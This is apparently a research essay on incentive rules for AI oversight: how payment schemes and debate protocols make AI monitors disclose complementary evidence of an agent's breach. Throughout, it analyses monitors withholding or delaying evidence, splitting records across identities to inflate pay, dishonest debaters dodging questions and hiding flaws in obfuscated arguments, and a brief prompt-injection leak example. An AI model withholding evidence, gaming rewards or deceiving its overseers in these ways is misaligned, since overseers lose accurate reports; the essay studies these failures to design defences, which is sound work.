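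The first step of the proof is easy to follow in the breach case. Let δ be the discount after each round of two turns, and D the shortfall after the first round. Each reporter can count on at least 0.311 bits, so together they must expect at least 0.622. The first round pays them 0.811 − D, and everything after it can pay at most δD. Therefore

0.811 − D + δD ≥ 0.622, which gives D ≤ 0.189/(1 − δ).

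If the payment halves every round, at most 0.38 of the 0.811 bits are still missing after one round. Repeating the argument for later rounds shows that the missing information declines exponentially.

The speed of disclosure depends on a ratio that Chen and colleagues call the complementarity coefficient, which is the sum of the two records' separate values divided by their value together. The coefficient starts at 0.77 in the breach case and can change as the reporters reveal more. If it never falls below 0.5 and pay halves every round, the bound on the shortfall drops by a third every four turns.

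Chen and colleagues exclude cases where the ratio is zero, as it is for the two halves of the switch record. No positive d would help there, because Alice's half earns nothing if it comes before Bob's and d² if it comes after. The file log also earns nothing on its own, so discounting doesn't help the two monitors either. Discounting does no strategic harm when the evidence is independent given the truth, because immediate honesty remains the only equilibrium. There is a little evidence that people respond to discounting. Axelrod and colleagues found that it led to earlier trades in an experimental parimutuel market, where winning bettors share the pool.

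### One sealed round

If everyone has to report at the same moment, nobody can wait for others to report first. But the reports have to contain the evidence itself. If the developer collected only forecasts, Alice and Bob would each honestly submit 50%, and the developer would learn nothing about the switch.

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2012) studies rules of this kind, under which participants report what they know and the organiser works out the forecast. The simplest rule scores each participant on the forecast that their own information supports. Other participants' reports don't affect that score, so honesty is optimal whatever they do. The rule gives Alice and Bob 0.311 bits each in the breach case, but nothing for the switch record.

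It also pays repeatedly for the same facts. In Conitzer's example, two of three participants have identical information that supports a forecast of 70%. The third has different information that also supports 70%, and all the information combined supports 90%. All three earn the same amount, although the judge needed only one of the first two.

Another of Conitzer's rules applies pay per improvement to the participants in a set order, and Alice can't change that order in a sealed round. The developer could also choose the order at random after receiving the reports. Alice would then have an equal chance of each position, and her expected pay in the breach case would be 0.406 bits, the average of 0.311 and 0.5.

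She would expect to earn half a bit for disclosing the switch record if Bob also discloses his half, and nothing if he doesn't. She earns nothing by staying silent, so she expects to do at least as well by disclosing. In the game with turns, disclosing first would have given Bob the whole bit. Mutual silence is still an equilibrium of the sealed round, but it is fragile because either of them could disclose without expecting to lose anything. A small cost of reporting would make it more stable.

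In a sealed round, nobody can build on what others found. A network monitor that needs a time and a file size from its colleague to find the suspicious upload must either submit its whole log or guess which entries to include. A second round would let it respond, but if the developer paid for each round separately, a monitor could save evidence for the second.

### Paying for what would be missing

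Under leave-one-out pay, an overseer earns the difference between the judge's score with all the evidence and the score without that overseer's contribution. Alice therefore earns 0.5 bits for her record whenever she hands it over, provided Bob also reports. She no longer gains by waiting, so a small deduction for lateness would give her a reason to report early.

The Shapley value, an older idea from cooperative game theory, instead averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. With two overseers, each earns the average of its payments for going first and going second. The table gives these averages in bits, assuming both overseers disclose their records.

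| Evidence | Value together | Leave-one-out, each | Leave-one-out, total | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password and open port | 0.811 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.406 |
| Two 80% detectors | 0.460 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.230 |
| File log and network log | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.152 | 0.038 |
| Two halves of the switch record | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Both methods give the file monitor credit for quoting the file size, while pay per improvement gives it none if it goes first. But leave-one-out pays more in total than the evidence is worth whenever the evidence is complementary. If ten monitors each held one piece of a switch record, and the answer depended on all ten, the developer would pay each monitor one bit, or ten bits in total, for one bit of information.

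Leave-one-out pay has the opposite fault when evidence overlaps. A cautious developer might give the password record to two monitors in case one stays silent. Each would then earn nothing, because the judge could have learned the same thing from the other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026), which credits each of a language model's answers for what it adds to the group, calls this problem mutual masking and uses Shapley values to reduce it. With the duplicated record, Shapley values would give each password monitor 0.187 bits and the port monitor 0.437.

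Leave-one-out pay does have an advantage when evidence takes effort to find, because an overseer who earns exactly what a check adds will make the check whenever it is worth the effort. Schoenebeck and colleagues use this pay rule in their Fair Prediction Market, a sealed round that pays all participants as if each had been the last to report. They prove that the market has an equilibrium with honest reports and the best possible level of effort among plans that treat everyone alike. The proof assumes that everyone's evidence has the same distribution and is independent given the truth.

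The incentive to make an effort only partly carries over to the breach case. If Bob checks the port, Alice will check for the password at any cost up to 0.5 bits, compared with 0.406 bits under a Shapley share. If each check costs 0.35 bits, both methods, like a team reward, also leave an equilibrium in which neither Alice nor Bob checks.

### Whether an AI judge can calculate Shapley shares

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) lists four conditions for dividing payments, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four: the payments add up to the total value, equal contributors earn the same, a participant who never adds anything earns nothing, and the payments for two combined tasks are the sum of the payments for each task.

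Complementary evidence can also make Shapley shares stable, meaning that no subgroup could create more value by leaving than its members already receive. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) cites a theorem that the shares are stable in convex games, where a participant adds more to a larger group. In the breach case, each overseer earns 0.406 bits, more than the 0.311 that one record is worth alone. The detectors' shares are not stable, since each earns 0.230 bits but would be worth 0.278 alone.

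Under Shapley pay, two monitors who report the same login split its value equally, because each has an even chance of coming first. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a proposal for training teams of language models, therefore overstates the penalty for duplicating another agent's work when it argues that the duplicator earns almost nothing under Shapley pay, a claim that fits leave-one-out pay better.

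The main obstacle is that an exact calculation needs the judge's forecast for every subset of the evidence, which means 4 forecasts for two monitors, 32 for five and more than a million for twenty. A person who has read both logs cannot forget one of them, so the developer would need a fresh human judge for each subset. An AI judge can start again with different inputs. To estimate the shares of retrieved documents, *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of ten model calls per document, or one per subset if that is fewer. Under that rule, twenty monitors would need 200 calls.

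Drawing a single order at random takes even less computation, because it needs only one new forecast for each monitor. The payments always add up to the total improvement, and everyone's expected pay equals their Shapley share. But the payments are noisy. For the switch record, one overseer gets the whole bit and the other gets nothing, so a model might need more training cases to learn that disclosure is worthwhile.

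Other shortcuts lose the feature of Shapley credit that matters most for complementary evidence. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models with what it presents as an approximation to Shapley credit. It credits each agent with the fall in the team's accuracy reward when that agent's work is removed from the record. This leave-one-out rule pays twice the Shapley share for half a switch record.

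Patel and colleagues designed their own shortcut for dividing payments among the sources that an AI search engine uses. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each one. The value of a group of sources is the sum of the group's best score on each point. On one set of questions that require several facts, the method closely matched human judgments of which sources were relevant, using 5.4% of the tokens the full calculation needed. But a source gets no credit for a point it supports only in combination with another source. Neither log alone supports the statement that the archive matches the password file in size, so neither monitor would earn anything for it.

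Even with enough computing power, the judge must be able to remove a monitor's evidence completely. If the network monitor's report quotes the file size, deleting the file monitor's report leaves that evidence in place, and the file monitor loses credit for it. The calculation therefore works better on separate records than on a discussion. The judge must also notice the match when it sees both logs, or neither monitor gets any credit.

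### Splitting one record among several identities

Payments that depend on who contributed can reward an overseer for posing as several overseers. Alice could encrypt her half of the switch record, submit it under one name and submit the key under another. The judge then needs three contributions instead of two. Alice's Shapley share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and Bob's falls to 1/3. In the breach case, the same trick raises her share from 0.406 to 0.437 bits.

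Leave-one-out pay is much more vulnerable to splitting. If Alice splits her record into two parts, each is indispensable, so her pay doubles. Splitting it into ten parts would multiply her pay by ten. Submitting the same readable record twice would earn her nothing, because either copy makes the other redundant. Under Shapley pay, duplication helps when evidence overlaps. If Alice and Bob saw the same login, she could raise her share from 1/2 to 2/3 by reporting it under two names.

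A developer who runs the monitors can prevent this more easily than the organiser of a public market can, because the developer can assign one identity to each log and pay for everything from that log together. The temptation could return if several copies of one model act as monitors and training rewards the model for their combined pay.

### Choosing a different scoring rule

A developer could also keep paying for each improvement but replace the log rule with one that makes the records substitutes, so that Alice earns more by going first. Let G(p) be the average score of someone who honestly forecasts p. A piece of evidence is worth the average rise in G it brings. Honest forecasts are optimal only if G is convex, meaning it never bends downward. Chen and Waggoner explain that the value of a report depends on how far it moves the judge's belief and how sharply G curves along the way. To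 favour early reports, the developer should put most of G's curvature near the judge's starting belief.

Anunrojwong turns this advice into a calculation. The conditions for substitutes are linear in the values of G at the beliefs the judge might reach, so a linear program can find a suitable rule or show that none exists. In the breach case, the judge starts at 25%, moves to 0% or 50% after one record, and reaches 0% or 100% after both. We can adjust G so that it is zero at 0% and 100% without changing anyone's incentives. Only one condition then remains:

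G(0.5) ≥ G(0.25).

The log rule fails this test because G is −1 at 50% and −0.811 at 25%. The two records were substitutes under the rule based on the decision to clear the agent, and that rule passes because G is −0.125 at 50% and −0.1875 at 25%.

This rule is bad for finding breaches because it pays only for forecasts below 25%, so Alice earns nothing by showing that the agent obtained the password. Adding a little less than a third of the log score would pay something for incriminating evidence and still make the first record worth at least as much as the second.

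The rule for clearing the agent doesn't bring out all of Alice's evidence early either, because the two records are substitutes only when she has to reveal all or nothing. If she can commit to a reporting plan, she does best by sending one message whenever there is no password and a third of the time when there is one. After that message, the judge puts the chance of a breach at 12.5% and clears the agent. Even if Bob then shows that the port was open, the chance rises only to 25%, where clearing the agent and leaving the case open are equally good. His record therefore adds nothing, and Alice earns 0.146 on average, compared with 0.125 for full disclosure.

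The same calculation shows why no rule can make the two halves of the switch record substitutes. The judge stays at 50% after the first half, so the condition becomes G(0.5) ≥ 0. A convex function that is zero at both ends cannot be positive in between, so the only rule that satisfies the condition pays nothing for any evidence. Anunrojwong's proof also covers cases where flips are rare, or where the outcome follows the record only some of the time. Like half the switch record, the file log leaves the judge's forecast unchanged, in this case at 1%, and no rule can pay for an unchanged forecast.

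A harmful rule is much easier to design by accident. Chen and Waggoner prove that for any evidence without a completely redundant component, some rule makes the pieces complements. Even where a good rule exists, the developer must know in advance how likely each combination of findings is. The number of possible beliefs can also grow exponentially with the number of monitors, although Anunrojwong finds efficient versions for some symmetric cases.

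### Paying for speed as well as information

A report that arrives after the upload has finished may be accurate and useless. Schoenebeck and colleagues designed the Marginal Value Prediction market for information that loses value over time. Participants each report once, when they choose. The market keeps a running forecast, p(t), and also calculates what the forecast would have been at each moment without participant i's report, p₋ᵢ(t). Once the outcome y is known, participant i earns

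∫ [S(p(t), y) − S(p₋ᵢ(t), y)] · h(t) dt,

where S is the scoring rule and h(t) is the importance of having a good forecast at time t. This is leave-one-out pay that accumulates from the moment of the report, so every delay gives up part of the reward.

The market provably has an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly and immediately, and puts in the best level of effort among plans that treat everyone alike. The market therefore removes the delay that the quadratic rule can cause when misconduct is rare.

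The market also avoids rewarding speed alone. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe "courtsiders", people who attend tennis matches and send out the results so that a bettor can trade seconds before everyone else. In one of their models of an ordinary prediction market, where everyone is looking for the same fact, the participants together spend as much on trying to be first as the information is worth. Paying monitors per improvement could similarly lead those with overlapping logs to waste computing power racing each other.

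Like the Fair Prediction Market, this market assumes that everyone's evidence has the same distribution and is independent given the truth. This lets it update the forecast by multiplying the odds by a fixed factor for each report. In the breach case, the password record and the open port each triple the odds. Starting from 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the two reports give odds of 3 to 1, so the market would put the chance of a breach at 75% even though the two records together prove it. For the switch record, each factor is 1, so the forecast stays at 50% even after the market receives both halves. The two monitors' reports would likewise leave the forecast at 1%.

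Instead of multiplying, an AI judge could forecast directly from the records, with and without each monitor's contribution. Under this version, if a decision is equally likely to come before or after Bob's report, Alice earns an average of 0.406 bits by reporting at the start and at most 0.25 bits by waiting for him. With the switch record, she earns half a bit whether she reports at the start or together with Bob, and less if she reports later. Monitors still have an incentive to report promptly, but the proof no longer applies, and the excess cost is the same as under leave-one-out pay.

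### Letting the buyer inspect evidence before paying

All these rules set the price of evidence by formula. The judge could instead use a market for information and buy only the evidence that seems worth its price, but it cannot tell what a record is worth without reading it. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the offers for the buyer and decide which to buy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that this model may still lack the context to value an offer. Their Recursive Inspection Protocol therefore lets it return to the market for information about the offers, then for information about the new offers it receives, up to a fixed depth.

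The buyer's model keeps every fact it buys along the way, which matters when facts are complementary. In their example, a buyer choosing a meal can learn that legumes are toxic, that rice is unhealthy and that boiling removes the toxins from legumes. If the model used the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy and then discarded it, the buyer would choose rice. With all three facts still available, the buyer chooses boiled legumes.

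Before seeing the offers, a buyer can provably expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in its class. In that class, a decision may use information bought to help with it, but not information that was offered but not bought. The theorem concerns what to buy from a given set of offers. It does not show that people with evidence will offer it, or do so early.

The protocol handles the switch record better than pay per improvement does in one respect, because the buyer's model can read both halves together and see that the pair settles the question. But the sellers still have to agree on prices. If the answer is worth 1 to the buyer and each seller asks for 0.6, the buyer is better off buying neither half. A monitor that is the only source of a log could also refuse to sell it, and inspection could not then reveal what it contained.

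Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider the protocol unsuitable for training AI models, where information takes a lot of effort to generate rather than already being on hand. For training they use the hindsight rewards described earlier, and they acknowledge that these can leave the best information unsaid when defending it takes too much effort. They hope to prove that the resulting loss never exceeds some measure of that effort, which is 100 in their example, but they haven't yet. Such a bound would rest on their assumption that every copy of the model has the same information, so a developer couldn't use it to work out how much two monitors with different logs might leave out.

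## Debate rules that make withholding costly

A developer can also keep the rewards the same and change what the debaters see, which questions they must answer, and what kinds of argument they may use. Such rules are especially useful under a verdict reward, because a debater whose record helps the other side gains nothing by showing it at any point in the debate.

### Giving both debaters all the evidence

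The most direct remedy is to let Alice and Bob read both records. Suppose they disagree about whether the safety switch ended up in the wrong position, and each has two turns. Whichever of them is right can settle the question alone by showing both the morning and the afternoon half, so the other gains nothing by staying silent. Kovařík and Carey's guarantee for feature debate also depends on one debater being able to settle the question alone, and it requires enough turns to show every relevant fact. Under pay per improvement, sharing the records also removes the reason to wait, because the first debater to report both halves earns the whole bit and the second earns nothing.

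Privacy can rule out giving both debaters the same evidence. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to decide whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether the conclusion is sound but has no right to the records. If both debaters have the records, either one could be dishonest and send them to the employer, so no debate rule can guarantee privacy.

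Security is a similar obstacle, because each additional model that can read the log of the password file is another that an attacker could trick into leaking it. Chiesa and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a crafted email or web page could make a vulnerable AI assistant do this.

A developer may have split the logs because no single model could read them all. A debater with access to a million lines it has never read is little better off than one without access. Keeping both logs in a searchable store would require less reading. If Alice knows the size of the password file, she could search for uploads of that size without Bob's cooperation, but she would first have to suspect that such an upload exists.

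### Questioning saved copies of a debater

When sharing is impossible, the rules can let one debater question the other. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles before judges who did not know the subject. Dishonest debaters often dodged questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, and the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Debaters also made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them.

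The team's solution was cross-examination. The rules save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy about the statement, and the copy has no information about what has happened since. The opponent can ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate, so a dishonest debater has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. The questioning happens outside the main debate and uses little of the judge's time.

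Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, but it could also help extract a hidden record. If each copy of Bob independently has a 20% chance of admitting that the port was open, ten questions would produce at least one admission 89% of the time. For Bob to have a 90% chance of keeping the secret through ten questions, each copy would have to conceal it about 99% of the time.

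A determined Bob could still manage this. Ten copies can all answer "closed" without coordinating, because the lie needs no detail. They would find it harder to give consistent answers about the time of the scan or the wording of the log entry, and harder still to evade a requirement to quote the original record.

Who asks the questions also matters. In the interactive debates of Khan and colleagues, the judge could ask clarifying questions after each round. When the evidence is split between the debaters, an opponent may have better questions than the judge. For example, a debater who has seen the size of the password file has a reason to ask about an upload's size, while the judge has no particular reason to.

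### When a judge can count silence against a debater

The developer can go further by requiring debaters to produce their records on request and telling the judge to count a refusal against them. If the judge knows that Bob has the port record and Bob refuses to produce it, the judge can infer that the port was open, by the same unravelling argument as before.

Judges already have to interpret silence under the rules in *Writeup*. If a debate ends because nobody is contesting any objection, the judge should assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that no other obvious ones exist. These assumptions are reasonable only if the silent debater could have found an objection. To interpret silence about a hidden record, the judge needs to know that the debater has the record, has noticed the relevant entry and is free to show it. A list of who can read which log establishes only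 that the debater has the record.

The judge must also know which finding would have hurt the silent debater. That is clear for the port but not for half of the switch record, where a fixed penalty works better. If the penalty for refusing to produce a record is losing the debate, Alice and Bob both comply, and each wins half the time on average. Neither does worse than if both had stayed silent.

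When Bob can plausibly claim to have no record, the developer has to check whether he is telling the truth. Suppose again that Alice has shown the password record, that Bob has the port record 80% of the time, and that his reward is one minus the judge's belief in a breach. If the judge trusts Bob to disclose whatever he has, the belief stays at 50% when he says he has nothing. Hiding an open port therefore raises his reward from 0 to 0.5. To remove that incentive, the expected penalty must be at least 0.5. If the developer audits one case in ten, the penalty must then be at least 5, which is five times the largest possible reward.

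A smaller penalty would still help. If the judge allows for the possibility that Bob is hiding an open port, Bob gains only 0.17, as before. If the expected penalty is between 0.17 and 0.5, Bob hides the record some of the time.

### Keeping the best argument for last

A forum post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), reports that critics trained through self-play held back their most valuable critique until the final turn, which swayed the judge's vote. The account is second-hand and includes no figures, but it suggests that trained models can learn to delay. Here, though, they delayed to have the last word rather than to benefit from complementary evidence.

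The post recommends a rule from American policy debate, where each speaker gives a constructive speech and later a rebuttal. Rebuttals may not introduce new arguments, and judges know to ignore any that appear. A researcher who replied to the post suggested a more flexible version, in which each side presents its full case at the start and may add an argument later only in direct response to something new.

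The exception matters for complementary evidence because a strict ban would exclude a match that the network monitor found only after the file monitor had quoted the file size. But the exception also gives the network monitor an excuse to wait for that quotation even if it noticed the upload earlier. With or without the exception, the rule affects only evidence that a debater eventually wants to present, so it doesn't affect the open port, which Bob never wants to present.

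The same researcher recommended an idea from Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which lets debaters give up a small part of their score for another round. If Bob saves a bad argument for the end, Alice can use an extra round to refute it. This helps when she has the evidence she needs, but it does not give her Bob's log. The researcher also noted that having both debaters speak at the same time would not, by itself, stop them from saving arguments for the last speech.

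Allowing only one critique would remove the opportunity to delay, and rebuttals added little in the tests described earlier, which involved no training. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* cautions that rebuttals might still be valuable during training.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Counting silence against a debater can backfire when the debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both her and her opponent, Bob, that the number is not prime, so at least one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which may be far beyond his computing power. If he picks a range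 at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They found it harder to expose similar arguments about physics. A dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a sub-claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then argue that the sub-claim is true and that the desired conclusion follows from it. After enough steps, the argument contains many plausible claims and perhaps only one false one. Honest arguments can be just as long and also depend on every step being right. In one such argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to side with the honest debater.

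*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles to deal with this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is, not find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim for which she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that sub-claim until the question is simple enough for a human to judge. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and she gains only if she correctly predicted the direction of his error.

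In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Alice will probably pick a true claim, which Bob gave a 90% probability of being true, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw equally well among ten smaller ranges, he is off by about 1 point in the next round. She therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

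Bob could give the same answer to a correct argument with ten steps that must all hold. He would give each step a 90% probability, which is only 10 points too low, yet be certain that the true conclusion was false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose the probability of error in each sub-claim is at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the probability of error in the conclusion is then at most ρ times ε, however the errors are combined. The value of ρ is 10 for the ten-step argument.

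The stability requirement prevents Alice from defending some true claims, but it doesn't help her defend false ones. Bob can still beat a false argument on average, stable or not, without much more computing power than she has. The protocol rejects true but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Each additional sub-claim raises the bound on Bob's computation roughly eightfold, so Alice can use only a few at a time. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

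Guan and Hou ran the first full test with trained language models in *When Debate Fails*, using reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probability estimates with a simpler choice. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims. Otherwise he selects one at random, and the debate continues on that sub-claim until a human can check it.

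Suppose Alice's claim is true if most published papers on a topic support it, and she says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. If Bob checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random, his chance of finding a mistake is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

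Sensitivity is 1 divided by the best chance Bob can guarantee himself of picking a false sub-claim when the conclusion is false. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. The table applies this definition to the earlier examples, which Li and colleagues do not discuss.

| Alice's argument | Sensitivity | Bob's guaranteed chance with one pick |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of papers agree, so most do | 4 | 1/4 |
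| 50 of 99 papers agree, so most do | 50 | 1/50 |
| All five conditions held, so there was a breach | 5 | 1/5 |
| One of the five conditions failed, so there was no breach | 1 | 1 |
| The agent flipped the switch an odd number of times on 1,024 occasions | 1,024 | 1/1,024 |

Sensitivity cannot exceed the number of sub-claims. An argument that every condition held reaches this maximum, as does any argument about whether a count is odd or even. With a limit of 4, Alice would lose immediately if she argued for a breach by listing five conditions, even if all five had held. The protocol therefore excludes many of the most complementary arguments instead of eliciting the evidence for them.

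Smaller combinations can be admissible. The password and the open port, for example, have a sensitivity of only 2. The earlier method of repeatedly halving the 1,024 occasions can also be admissible, because it has a sensitivity of 2 at each of its ten levels. But if Bob does not know which half contains the error, his chance of reaching it is still only 1 in 1,024, so checking the argument would take about as much work as checking every occasion.

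Low sensitivity greatly reduces the amount of checking needed. Suppose Alice supports her claim with 99 sub-claims, each of those with another 99, and each of those with 99 more, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the sensitivity is 4 at each level, a single run catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 190 runs catch it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment comes from asking questions.

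The protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and because Bob has an honest strategy that works whatever Alice does. He needs to understand the structure of her argument, but he doesn't need to know which part is false.

None of this gives Bob a reason to reveal a private record. Both protocols were designed for debaters who have too little computing power to find a flaw, not for debaters with different evidence. Li and colleagues' guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if she can answer every sub-claim herself, which she can't do if only Bob has the port log. This is an inference from the protocol's assumptions, since Li and colleagues do not study private evidence.

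A limit on sensitivity could still influence which evidence a developer collects. If nine detectors watch for the same intrusion and six raise the alarm, two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so the sensitivity is 3. An argument based on that majority is much less vulnerable to a missing or mistaken report than one that depends on two logs matching. But adding detectors doesn't help if the match between the logs is the only sign of the theft.

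### What disclosure can give away

Rules that bring out more evidence can also expose information not needed for the verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Each hint can be too slight to affect the verdict, but together they can reveal a good deal over a long debate. Additional rounds give debaters more time to present complementary evidence, but also more opportunities to leak unneeded information.

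As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge small deviations that point in the same direction over several rounds. This requires the judge to do more checking. It also limits only the kind of leak they studied and does not make the transcript confidential.

Giving the secret to only one debater doesn't guarantee privacy either. In zero-knowledge oversight, the judge would learn only that the conclusion is correct. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, and so is a much weaker guarantee that the judge and the opponent cannot recover the whole secret. This is because some claims can be checked only by asking an outside source, and the question itself may contain the secret. For example, to have a laboratory test a new drug, the judge would have to submit the molecule.

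One proposal is for the source to cryptographically sign each answer. A company could then prove that it holds genuine laboratory results supporting its claim without showing the results or the molecule. The laboratory would still see the molecule, and everyone would have to trust it to sign only genuine results.

A server could sign its log entries in the same way, but this would not solve the two monitors' problem. The method has a single prover who holds the whole secret, whereas each monitor has only half of the match. A monitor could also decline to offer a proof, and the judge would again have to interpret its silence.

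Confidentiality makes that harder, because a monitor or debater may have a legitimate reason to say nothing. In the breach example, suppose the judge knows that Bob has the port record, but privacy rules forbid Bob to show 20% of such records, whatever they contain. The judge then has to treat Bob's silence as if Bob had no record in those cases. A reviewer with permission to read confidential records could tell the judge whether a refusal was justified. For the file and network logs, the reviewer would need access to both.
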